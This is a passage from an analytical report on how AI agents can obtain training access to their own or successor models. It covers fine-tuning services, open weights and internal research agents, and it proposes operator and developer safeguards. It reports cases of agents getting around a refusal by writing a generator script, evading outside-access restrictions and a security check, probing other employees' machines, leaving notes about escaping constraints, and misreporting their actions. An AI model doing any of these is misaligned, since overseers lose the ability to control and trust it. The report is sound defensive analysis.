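Services that train open-weight models have no such gap between the models they tune and the models people run. The best documented is Tinker, from Thinking Machines. The company announced in *Tinker* that anyone could sign up without a waiting list, and that customers could now train Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. By April 2026, Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* included models that people use to run agents, such as Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, several Qwen3 and Llama models, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

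Tinker also gives the customer more control than OpenAI's service, where the customer uploads a file and waits for the training to finish. A Tinker customer's own program controls the training through calls that compute the gradients, apply an update and sample answers from the model. The program can use any reward and decide what to do next after each update. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and according to Thinking Machines' *tinker-cookbook*, customers can download the trained weights and use them elsewhere. Because the original weights are public, a customer needs to download only the adapter from Tinker to rebuild the changed model on other hardware.

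| Service | Models it trains | Could an agent train its own model there? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing customers | Only if it runs on one of these |
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, some Llama, Phi and Mistral models | Only if it runs on one of these |
| Google Cloud, spring 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others | Not if it ran on Gemini 3.x |
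| Amazon Bedrock, May 2026 | Claude models that Sawers does not name | Uncertain |
| Tinker, July 2026 | Inkling, Kimi-K2.5, gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and others | Yes, for any agent on a listed model |

In July 2026, Thinking Machines released a model of its own, Inkling, with 975 billion weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker immediately. To advertise this option, Thinking Machines asked Inkling to fine-tune itself.

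The goal was for the model to answer without using the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, including a grader that gave ten points to any answer without an "e" and zero to all others. Tinker trained the model for 96 steps, and the job finished after about 27 minutes. The new version did better at the task in Inkling's evaluation. Inkling then ran a script that submitted the new checkpoint as its replacement and ended its turn, so that a separate supervisor could relaunch it with the new weights.

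This is the clearest public case of an agent using a commercial service to train the model it was running on. It was a company demonstration of a single run, and the company had asked for every step. Inkling did not choose or control the last step, the relaunch, which the supervisor carried out. The published log doesn't indicate whether a person had to approve the relaunch. The grader would have given full marks to an empty answer, so its result is no evidence that the new version still wrote good English.

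The demonstration also shows how much hardware a service supplies. At 16 bits per weight, Inkling's weights take up 1.95 terabytes, which would fill more than 24 GPUs with 80 GB each before any training began. Few agents could obtain that much hardware unnoticed, but a Tinker customer needs only an API key. Thinking Machines also runs Inkling for agents on the same service. Cloudflare's *Inkling* describes a trial version of the interface that supports tool use and is meant for low-traffic testing.

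### MetaClaw, an agent that trains while its user is away

Inkling was updated once, whereas the system described in *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updates a personal agent's model as the agent works. The system is an add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use through messaging apps and that can work with the files and command line on their computers.

The user sets up the loop by running a setup program, choosing a model and entering a key for Tinker or a similar service called MinT, according to the software's public instructions (aiming-lab, *MetaClaw*, 2026). Training is off by default until the user enables it. From then on, MetaClaw sits between OpenClaw and the model and records their exchanges.

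MetaClaw improves the agent in two ways. After a failure, a language model looks at what went wrong and writes a short rule, such as making a backup before changing a file. MetaClaw adds the rule to the agent's prompt immediately, and the weights stay the same. More slowly, it collects scored examples of the agent's work and uses them for reinforcement learning on the cloud service. Xia and colleagues write the second step as

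θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ∇ E[R(π(· | τ, S))],

where θ stands for the model's weights, τ for a task, S for the rules in the prompt and π for what the agent does. R is the score, which comes from a separate judge model (GPT-5.2 in the default settings). The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, E is an average over the collected examples, and α sets the size of the step. In words, each update moves the weights in the direction that raises the agent's average score, given the rules it already has. In practice the changes go into a LoRA adapter.

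When a new rule takes effect, MetaClaw discards the earlier training examples. Otherwise, training would penalise the model for mistakes the rule had already fixed.

Loading the new weights interrupts the agent, for several minutes according to aiming-lab, so MetaClaw waits to train until the user appears to be away. Once enough examples have accumulated, training can start during the user's sleeping hours (by default 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.), after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's Google Calendar. If the user comes back, training pauses until the next opportunity.

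Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required the agent to produce a file that passed every automatic check.

| Model and method | Accuracy, first part (30 days) | Files passing all checks | Accuracy, second part (14 days) | Files passing all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
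| Kimi-K2.5 with rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

Training helped Kimi more than the rules did. In the first part, the rules raised its accuracy by 6.9 points, and training raised it by another 12.3. Only training increased the number of files it finished correctly. In one example, the agent had to add a four-field record to a log. With a rule about the date format, it still left out one field, but after training it filled in all four.

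The system's designers wrote the test themselves, and its tasks repeatedly call for the same few habits, such as backups, date formats and file names. Xia and colleagues caution that gains of this size may not carry over to real use. They also did not test training without the rules, so the effect of training alone is unknown. Kimi's multiple-choice results fell slightly after training, a small example of the side effects that a self-updating agent might miss. Still, the increase in completed files is large and appears in both parts of the test.

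Xia and colleagues' results table has no row for GPT-5.2 with training because their full system needs a cloud service that can train the model. They could write rules for GPT-5.2, which belongs to OpenAI, but they could change the weights of only the open model.

MetaClaw's user turns on the training loop and a scheduler starts each update, so the agent never decides to train. However, the training examples come from the agent's own behaviour, so how it acts now partly determines how it will act after later updates. The settings are also in an ordinary text file on the user's computer, where the agent works. An agent that could edit this file might be able to replace the judge or, if a key were present, turn training on. Xia and colleagues do not report any such tampering, but it would be hard for a user to spot because the software is designed to change the model while nobody is watching.

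### What a provider can see

A provider that runs the training can monitor it closely. OpenAI's job record lists the customer's organisation, the training file, the base model, the settings and the number of tokens. The provider also has the customer's payment details. It can read the training data before using it, and can refuse a customer or cancel a job. Screening is imperfect, so some harmful jobs will get through.

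The provider can also test the tuned model. OpenAI appears to do this, since customers have complained that their jobs failed an automatic check of the model's refusals. If customers cannot download the tuned model, it runs only on the provider's servers, where the provider can look for misuse. By default, OpenAI stores answers from its main interface for 30 days. If a problem appears later, it can switch the model off.

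Providers find it much harder to tell who started a job. The record names an organisation, and a request from an agent using its employer's key looks just like one from an engineer's script. An account may run an agent on a model, train that model and then switch to the new version, but even this pattern proves little, because MetaClaw produces it when working as intended.

The customer is in a better position than the provider to recognize unauthorized training, because it knows which of its programs should be training models. It can also withhold permission from all the others. Microsoft Foundry requires a particular role for fine-tuning and may require further permissions for deployment. A company could let an agent prepare a training job but leave the release of the new model to a person. Checking the bill is a weaker precaution, because a job of a few thousand tokens costs very little.

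Tinker customers can download the models they train. If they do, the provider can no longer see what the downloaded model does or switch it off. Checks during training and before the download therefore matter more for a service of this kind. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines tested how well it refuses dangerous requests, but those results apply to the model as released. The company says it is still studying how fine-tuning on Tinker affects the model's safety behaviour.

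## Models with openly released weights

Nobody needs a fine-tuning service to retrain an open-weight model, because the weights are public. For example, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B can download the same 54 GB of weights as its operator (the person or company running it) without breaking into anything. With suitable hardware, it can train that copy using ordinary software. If it can also change which file the server loads, it can replace the model it runs on with the retrained copy.

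### Where the file is

An agent has the least to do when its weights are already on the machine where it works. It can read the file, start a training program and save the result beside the original. The GPU may not have enough memory, because it already holds the served copy. Serving a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB, and training an adapter for it takes about another 57 GB, which together are too much for one 80 GB GPU. The agent could compress the frozen weights, or write a script that stops the server, trains the copy and restarts the server, though the agent would not be running during the training.

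Many operators run the agent and its model on separate machines, so the agent can reach the model only by sending requests over a network. Such an agent has to download the weights and find hardware to train them on. Downloading is easy. At one gigabit per second, 54 GB takes about seven minutes, and the 1.95 TB of Inkling take a little over four hours. An egress limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only outgoing data. Hardware is harder to get, since the agent needs a cloud account and a means of payment, or an operator's password that gives it both. If the agent rents training through a service such as Tinker, it needs a key to that service instead of hardware.

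Training on rented hardware produces a second, changed copy of the model and leaves the copy the operator serves unchanged. The new copy runs only as long as someone pays for it. To run on it, the agent would have to bring the file back to the operator's hardware or change the address to which its software sends requests.

If the operator has privately fine-tuned the model, the public file is only the version the fine-tuning started from, not the agent's current weights. An agent could check by comparing hashes of the two files (short codes computed from their contents), but an agent that can read the served file doesn't need the download.

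### Irregular's experiment

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, tested the easier case, in which the agent had access to everything it needed. The paper gives more detail on the coding agent that fixed a tool for an invented query language, kelp, by retraining the Qwen model that both the agent and the tool used. They ran on separate instances of the model, loaded from the same checkpoint.

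A user might ask the application to add a column containing each rating minus 1.09. The correct answer was

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

Because Irregular had invented kelp, no model could have learned it in its original training. The application initially scored 0% on a set of test queries, so any later success had to come from the agent's repair.

TechRadar reported that the agent's instructions mentioned users' complaints about kelp queries and ended, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." The shell, or command line, gave the agent access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software and the weights, and let the agent put a new model into service.

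The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model and then retrained it. The application and every later session of the coding agent used the new version.

Irregular's executive summary compares the conditions but doesn't give the number of runs or how often the agent replaced the model. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and the weights, and less likely when the application had a clear fix that didn't change the model. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. These comparisons suggest what an operator should change, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to retrain its model in a month of ordinary maintenance.

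### Private data and a lost refusal

Irregular also tested whether private information could get into the weights during such a repair. It planted six made-up values in the fine-tuning data: an API key, an email address, a home address and three other unique strings. TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce the API key and both addresses without access to the fine-tuning data.

Three out of six is too small a sample to estimate how much a model would usually leak. But the result matters for anyone who protects information by restricting access to files. If only two employees may open a customer database, and an agent trains a model on an extract from it, anyone who can send the model a question might then get a customer's address. Deleting the extract afterwards wouldn't help, because the address is now in the weights. The operator would have to restore the old checkpoint and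 cancel any exposed keys.

In the test with the fictional competitors, the trained refusal also made the repair harder, because the model would refuse if simply asked for good answers to use as training examples. The agent got around this by writing a program to generate the records. The refusal had blocked the model from writing certain text directly, but not from writing code that produced it. Later coding agents lost the refusal too.

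### What the set-up made easy

Irregular removed most of the practical difficulties. The agent didn't need to find the weights, rent a GPU or obtain a password for the release system. Kelp also suits training unusually well, because its strict rules let a program generate thousands of correct examples and check the answers, as in mathematics.

The arrangement is still realistic. A company that runs a capable open-weight model on its own servers has a good reason to use it for several jobs, because each extra copy takes up expensive memory. Irregular points out that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they produce a lasting change that nobody separately approved. The agent's instructions specified a goal but not a method. An engineer given the same instructions and permissions might reasonably have trained the model too.

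The experiment provides little evidence about motive. The agent had a task, the model was performing badly at it, and fine-tuning is a standard remedy. The agent changed its own model because Irregular had used the same checkpoint for the agent and the application. The effect of offering a simpler fix also fits the explanation that the agent was trying to complete its task, since an agent that wanted to alter itself would presumably care less about whether it could repair the application another way. A more direct test would give the application a different model from the agent's and compare how often the agent chose to train. If it trained equally often, its choice probably didn't depend on the weights being its own.

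Motive may matter less here than in most discussions of AI systems that change themselves. An agent that is only trying to fix a query tool can still remove a refusal its operator relies on, and would have no reason to hide the change or look for it.

### How self-training weakened refusals

Irregular's agent removed a refusal because its task called for it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that refusals also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. They study agents that change through their own experience, and call harmful changes "misevolution". The paper covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, but only the experiments on weights concern training access. For example, one coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% because of notes added to its context, with no change to its weights.

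For the weights, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after three kinds of self-training.

| Training method | Model it started from | Where the training material came from |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights, general and coding versions | The model invents coding tasks and then solves them |
| AgentGen | Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights | The model invents environments, then planning tasks within them |
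| SEAgent | UI-TARS with 7 billion weights, a model that operates a computer | New tasks of rising difficulty, based on the agent's recent failures |

They then ran standard safety tests, most of which involve sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it answers safely. One test uses requests for malicious code, and another exposes computer-using agents to hazards such as phishing websites. Every model that had trained on its own data became less safe. Absolute-Zero trained on coding problems, and Shao and colleagues stress that safety fell even when a model's self-written data contained nothing openly harmful.

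To see when the damage occurred, they ran Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps on two of the 7-billion-parameter models and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout. An operator who compares each new version only with the previous one can miss such a decline, because each drop can look acceptable while the total loss grows. Comparing each version with the original avoids this.

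The computer-using agent changed most visibly. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites. It had been trained to complete tasks, and refusing a task leaves it incomplete, so this training may simply have made refusal rarer. Shao and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated practice strengthens an agent's focus on its goal until it neglects its limits.

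They also tried to repair the loss of safety with a short round of safety training after the self-training. This raised the 7-billion-parameter general model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A longer or better-designed round might do more.

Some of these declines probably don't reflect a loss of trained caution, because several of the Qwen models were base models that had not been post-trained. A base model may give a safe answer because it strays off topic, and training it to answer the question would then make it more dangerous without removing any refusal. The results for the Llama model and the computer-using agent are better evidence of such a loss, because both had already been post-trained.

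The study also doesn't show that training on self-written data is worse than other fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the customer doesn't intend it. Separating the effect of self-written data from the effect of fine-tuning in general would require training the same models on similar tasks written by people. But the practical risk for an agent that retrains itself to fix a query tool is the same either way.

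### What the developer can do before release

A developer that offers a model only as a service can quickly switch it off or replace it. It loses both abilities once it releases the weights. Even if it deletes the download page, copies remain on other people's machines, and anyone who has one can share it. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. The licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to discover a violation before it can enforce the licence, and an agent retraining a model on a private server would leave little evidence for the developer to find.

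The precautions that matter therefore come before release. Refusals are the least durable of these. An agent removed one in Irregular's test, and people routinely strip them from public models. Shao and colleagues attribute this partly to developers usually adding refusals in post-training, the last and smallest part of the training process, so they may be only a shallow layer over what the model learned earlier.

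Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearse the attack during training. A program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt works less well. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

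L_useful(θ) + λ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))].

The first term keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. In the second, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_resist is high if the attack succeeded, and E averages over many different attacks. λ sets how much resistance matters relative to usefulness.

The weakness of this approach is that it simulates only some attacks. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested it and a similar method and found that small changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat them. An agent wouldn't need special knowledge to find such a change, because it could use trial and error. The agents in PostTrainBench kept rewriting the same script with different settings until something worked.

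Filtering the training data has held up better. If the training data leaves out a subject, an attacker has to teach it to the model from the beginning instead of uncovering hidden knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. This is a serious gap for agents, since one with a search tool can put the missing information into its own context.

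Each method tries to keep a modified model from acquiring one particular dangerous ability, but leaves the weights as easy to train as before for any other purpose. A developer would find it hard to go further. Many customers choose an open-weight model because they can adapt it, and filtering out knowledge of how to train neural networks would damage a model sold for programming.

A developer can also attack its own model before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered version still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights. A test of this kind accounts for later tampering, but its result depends on how good the tester's training methods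 are, and other people's methods will keep improving after the weights are public.

In a staged release, a developer can offer the model as a service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights months later if nothing alarming has turned up. The delay is useful only if the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights. Thinking Machines did not stage its release of Inkling, which people could download and fine-tune as soon as it came out.

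Withholding a model's weights is the only precaution that fully closes this channel for that model, at least until someone steals them. It does not affect models that have already been released, and a developer whose business depends on open release would have to give up its product.

### What the operator can do afterwards

After release, whoever runs the agent controls its access to the weights, and the most useful precautions are ordinary file permissions. An operator can make the weights read-only for the agent's account. In *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026), GPT-6 Astra worked under this limit. It could read a damaged image-and-text model but could not write to it, so it had to submit a program that produced a patch, a list of changes to at most two million weights. If a session ended without a valid patch, the model stayed as it was. In one set of tests,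 the patches raised the model's score from 38.5 to 83.9, so the restriction didn't prevent useful work. Astra's patches barely improved a version with rounded weights, apparently because Astra had been locating the damage from traces in the weights' last digits.

An agent with read-only access to a model's weights can still copy them, train the copy in another folder, and edit the setting that determines which folder the server loads. The operator therefore has to protect that setting and the command that restarts the server as carefully as the weights.

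Separate accounts make it easier to let an agent run training experiments without letting it change the model that users receive. One account runs the server and can only read the approved checkpoint. The other, which the agent can use, runs training jobs and can write only to a folder that the server never reads. A release process that the agent can't control moves a checkpoint from that folder to the one the server reads. An agent that maintains an application probably doesn't need either account or any access to the GPUs.

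Operators could also avoid Irregular's particular problem by running the coding agent and the application from different checkpoints. A faulty repair would still reach the application's users, but it would not change the agent that had to correct it later. This would require memory for a second copy of the weights.

The last safeguard is a person's approval before a new model goes into service. The Rio Times notes that Fan and colleagues, whose open model edited a copy of its own weights, ask for this approval for every model made by a model. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a commercial use of this safeguard, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 edits the weights of large recommendation systems. The agent works in a restricted shell. It evaluated more than 2,000 possible edits and discarded those whose effect reversed on a different day's data. Engineers choose which of the remaining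 edits to try on real users, and decide from the results which to keep. The agent deploys a model only after an engineer approves it. Here the agent edits other models, but the same procedure would work if it edited its own weights.

The engineers could not have reviewed 2,000 edits by hand, so they depended on the agent to filter them. The agent had also built the software that tested the edits, and it checked this software against the company's own evaluation system before starting. That check is essential because the approver would otherwise have only the agent's own measurements as evidence. A person also can't judge a new model by reading billions of changed weights. The approver needs test results that the agent didn't produce, including tests of refusals. The approver also needs to see the training data, because a stray API key is much easier to find there than in the finished weights.

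The agent should also lack the permission to grant approval. In PostTrainBench, a written rule didn't stop an agent from using a forbidden key several hours later, and an instruction to wait for an engineer could fail in the same way.

Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, saving versions of the agent with the safe ones marked, and testing a way to restore them. They call such measures necessary but not sufficient. Restoring an old checkpoint removes whatever the model has learned since, but it doesn't undo what the changed model did or recover private data it has already given to a user.

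All of this assumes that the operator has set up accounts and permissions. Someone who runs an open-weight agent on a home computer often gives it their own user account, and the agent can then read, train and replace its model without asking permission. Running the model server under a second account that the agent can't change would stop it from replacing the model, but not from training another copy.

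## AI agents with research permissions inside the developer

A developer keeps a closed model's weights close to the systems where its researchers run experiments. Those researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents. These agents often have training access already, because their task is to train models. An agent may also change the next model that the developer releases to everyone, which would affect far more people than a customer fine-tuning a private copy.

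Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes internal models as increasingly shaping and monitoring the development of their successors. How much power this gives an agent depends on its tasks and its account's permissions.

### What each task gives the agent

An agent has direct training access if it can trigger a change to a checkpoint by itself. It has indirect influence if it alters something a training run uses, such as the data, while someone else decides whether to start the run. The affected model may be the agent's own served copy, a successor, or a sibling (another copy made from the same checkpoint, usually for an experiment).

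Most of these tasks correspond to some part of a single step of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · E[ r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x; θₜ) ].

The symbols θ, α, E and ∇ mean the same as in MetaClaw's update. x is a task, y is the model's answer, r is its score, and p(y | x; θₜ) is the probability that the model gives that answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

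Whoever prepares the data chooses the tasks x, and whoever designs the reward chooses r. The person or agent that launches the job picks the starting weights θ₀, and the training code carries out the whole calculation. Whoever selects a checkpoint decides which θₜ to keep.

| Task | What it gives the agent | Model it usually affects |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Indirect influence | A sibling or successor |
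| Preparing data | Indirect influence | A sibling or successor |
| Designing rewards | Indirect influence, often strong | A sibling or successor |
| Launching a job | Direct training access | Whichever model the job trains |
| Grading answers during training | Close to direct access, since each grade affects the next update | The model in training |
| Grading finished models | Indirect influence on which version survives | A successor |
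| Choosing checkpoints | No new changes, but control over which ones last | A successor, or the agent itself if it can choose the served copy |
| Searching the literature | Neither | None |

Small differences in permission can move a task from one row to another. An agent that can only read a training run's logs has no influence on the weights. If it may also restart the job after a crash, it has direct access, because it can choose the settings and the checkpoint for the restart.

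A model can also do several of these jobs during its own development. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, OpenAI's Codex team used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in the training, manage deployment and evaluate test results. The early versions could help produce the later version without changes to their own weights.

### An agent that can edit data but not train

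Suppose a developer lets an agent edit the script that selects fine-tuning examples for the developer's next model. The agent is not allowed to launch a training run or open any checkpoint. The dataset has 200,000 examples, of which 6,000 (3%) are refusals of harmful requests.

An engineer asks the agent to remove broken answers. Many of these stop after a few words, so the agent adds a filter that drops every answer shorter than 20 words. This removes 10,000 examples, including 5,400 refusals, because refusals tend to be short too. The remaining 190,000 examples contain only 600 refusals, about 0.3%.

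The engineer then launches the run, and the successor will probably refuse less often than it should. The agent never touched any weights, and its own served copy is unchanged. An agent that wanted a more compliant successor could have written the same line. A reviewer would see a sensible quality filter in either case, but could find the problem by counting refusals before and after the edit, without guessing the agent's motive.

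An agent that can edit training data but can't launch a run is still quite limited. It can't choose the starting checkpoint, try other settings or test the result, whereas the PostTrainBench agents relied heavily on repeated attempts. It has to predict how its edits will affect a model it hasn't seen. It could probably make that model refuse less by deleting refusals from the data, but giving the model a precise new tendency in one attempt, without testing, would be much harder.

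Permission to edit the script that writes the training dataset amounts to training access if a scheduler starts a run every night with the latest version of the script, because an agent's edit is then enough to change the weights. If the script runs under the training job's account, the agent's code also gets that account's permissions, which may include permission to write checkpoints. The developer can prevent both problems by having a person launch each run from an approved version of the script, and by running the script under an account that can write only the dataset.

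### How much of the research agents do

The published figures all come from the companies themselves and measure different things. In its September 2026 index of research automation, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

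OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices.

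Running time is a poor measure of achievement, since an agent can spend a day on an idea that fails. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents also still needed help with harder tasks, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

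MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used an internal version of its M2.7 model to set up a research agent for its reinforcement learning team. The agent tracked experiments, analysed measurements and fixed code, and the researchers stepped in for critical decisions. MiniMax estimates that the model covers 30% to 50% of the workflow, according to The Decoder. In a separate experiment, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's programming performance without human help. In each round it studied the failures, changed code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change.

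MiniMax claims a 30% gain on its internal tests from that experiment. The gain may have come largely from the software around the model, because the description mentions changes to code but none to weights. The 30% figure may also be too high. If M2.7 chose its changes using the same tests that MiniMax used to report the gain, over 100 rounds it would have kept some changes that scored well only by chance.

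These totals don't show how much training access the agents have. OpenAI's figure would be 3.1 whether its agents could launch runs on its best model or only edit code for drawing graphs. Its breakdown by task is more useful. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and run monitoring have also increased notably, while high-level planning remains a minimal share of what the agents write. This suggests that the agents have considerable indirect influence on their successors and that people still choose the direction. The breakdown doesn't show who can start a run.

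The volume of work also affects how well people can check it. Anthropic reported in June that Claude writes over 80% of its code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there. A reviewer with a long queue is likely to approve the one-line filter in the example above because nothing about it looks wrong.

### What OpenAI found in its own internal use

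OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the most detailed public account of an internal agent exceeding its permissions. It concerns an unreleased general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture that spring. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, then paused access after it did things that the company's existing tests had not predicted.

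One of these incidents happened during training research. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better learning rate schedule. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, participants submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access before publishing its method.

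OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already copied the method. One was Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the submission in its result. The company Prime Intellect was testing that model on the same contest. An unreleased OpenAI model thus improved how an Anthropic model trained a third network. That network was only a small one in a contest, but a useful method could spread the same way inside a laboratory, where each agent starts from the previous agent's results.

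In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. It continued after a security check blocked it, and told the user that it was evading the check. OpenAI concludes that a series of steps can each look acceptable and still lead to a result that nobody would approve. Similarly, an agent with separate permissions for code and data in a training pipeline may make many small permitted edits that together have an effect a reviewer would have rejected as a single change.

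Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity.

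The evidence for that rating is limited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of actions caught, and it acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the misbehaviour. The missed actions also raise some concern about training access. In one case the model logged in to other live machines belonging to its user, then tried and failed to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason. The attempt caused no reported harm, and the model seems to have been looking for a missing resource. But a colleague's research machine may well hold training data or keys for launching jobs, so the severity of the same behaviour would depend on what the model found.

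By July 20, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but objects to relying on repairs of this kind. He argues that the model will still break restrictions when that helps it finish a task, and that later models will be better at it, so catching more attempts doesn't remove the cause. OpenAI also changed the model's training, which partly answers the objection, but a few weeks without serious circumvention can't show whether the change will hold in a more capable successor.

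None of the cases in the July account involved a model changing its own weights. The closest published example of a model trying to influence its successors is a Reuters report, quoted by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", with instructions for getting free of the company's constraints. Such notes affect a later model only if it reads them or the developer includes them in its training data. The notes may not have been meant for later models, since agents routinely leave notes for their own next session.

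Outsiders learn of such cases mainly because the company chooses to publish them. By Transformer's count, the July account appeared at least ten weeks after the GitHub incident, and US state laws on frontier AI require little detail about internal use. In September OpenAI added a voluntary reporting scheme, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models, but cover internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. A model can therefore work on its successor for months before the developer has to publish anything about its risks.

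### Narrower permissions

A developer can let an agent run experiments without giving it the weights. The agent requests a training run and specifies the dataset, method and settings. A separate program runs the training, stores the checkpoint where the agent can't reach it, and returns only the scores, much like a commercial fine-tuning service inside the company. This prevents the agent from copying the weights or editing them directly. Most experiments would work nearly as well, because a researcher usually needs the results rather than the checkpoint.

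An interface that lets agents order training runs without seeing the weights still gives them training access to every model it accepts. If those models include the agent's own checkpoint, the agent can order changes to a copy of itself. The developer therefore has to choose carefully which models the interface accepts. It can open small research models to any agent and require a person's permission to train the served model or the candidates to succeed it.

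Separate permissions for code, data and launch prevent any single account from carrying out the whole process. The separation is weaker if three agents running on the same model hold these permissions, because they would share the same blind spots. An agent checking a filter written by another copy of its model may well find it as reasonable as the writer did. A person, or failing that a quite different model, should control at least one of the steps.

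Human approval works best for large runs, which are few and expensive. It would be impractical for every small experiment, because a run like those in PostTrainBench costs about $30 and a researcher may have several agents working at once. A sensible rule would base the level of approval on what a run could affect, so a small job that starts from a candidate successor would get more attention than a large one on a toy model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed work in its research clusters individually before letting it resume, and cut the privileges that accounts held all the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

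Records of where data came from help after a mistake. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI recommends that developers be able to trace everything a misaligned model contributed to later training, such as examples it wrote or grades it gave (summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). In the case of the missing refusals, such a record would identify every checkpoint trained on the filtered dataset, but the developer would still have to retrain or replace those checkpoints.

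The agent must also be unable to tamper with the records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports a recommendation to keep transcripts of agents' work in storage that accepts new entries but no edits. This matters more if agents' own reports are unreliable. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. According to press reports cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base, so a reliable record of what came from the rejected version would be useful.

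### Safety cases before training

A safety case has to justify a whole run, not just the single actions that permissions restrict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to advanced AI, covering both deployment and development, which includes training and fine-tuning.

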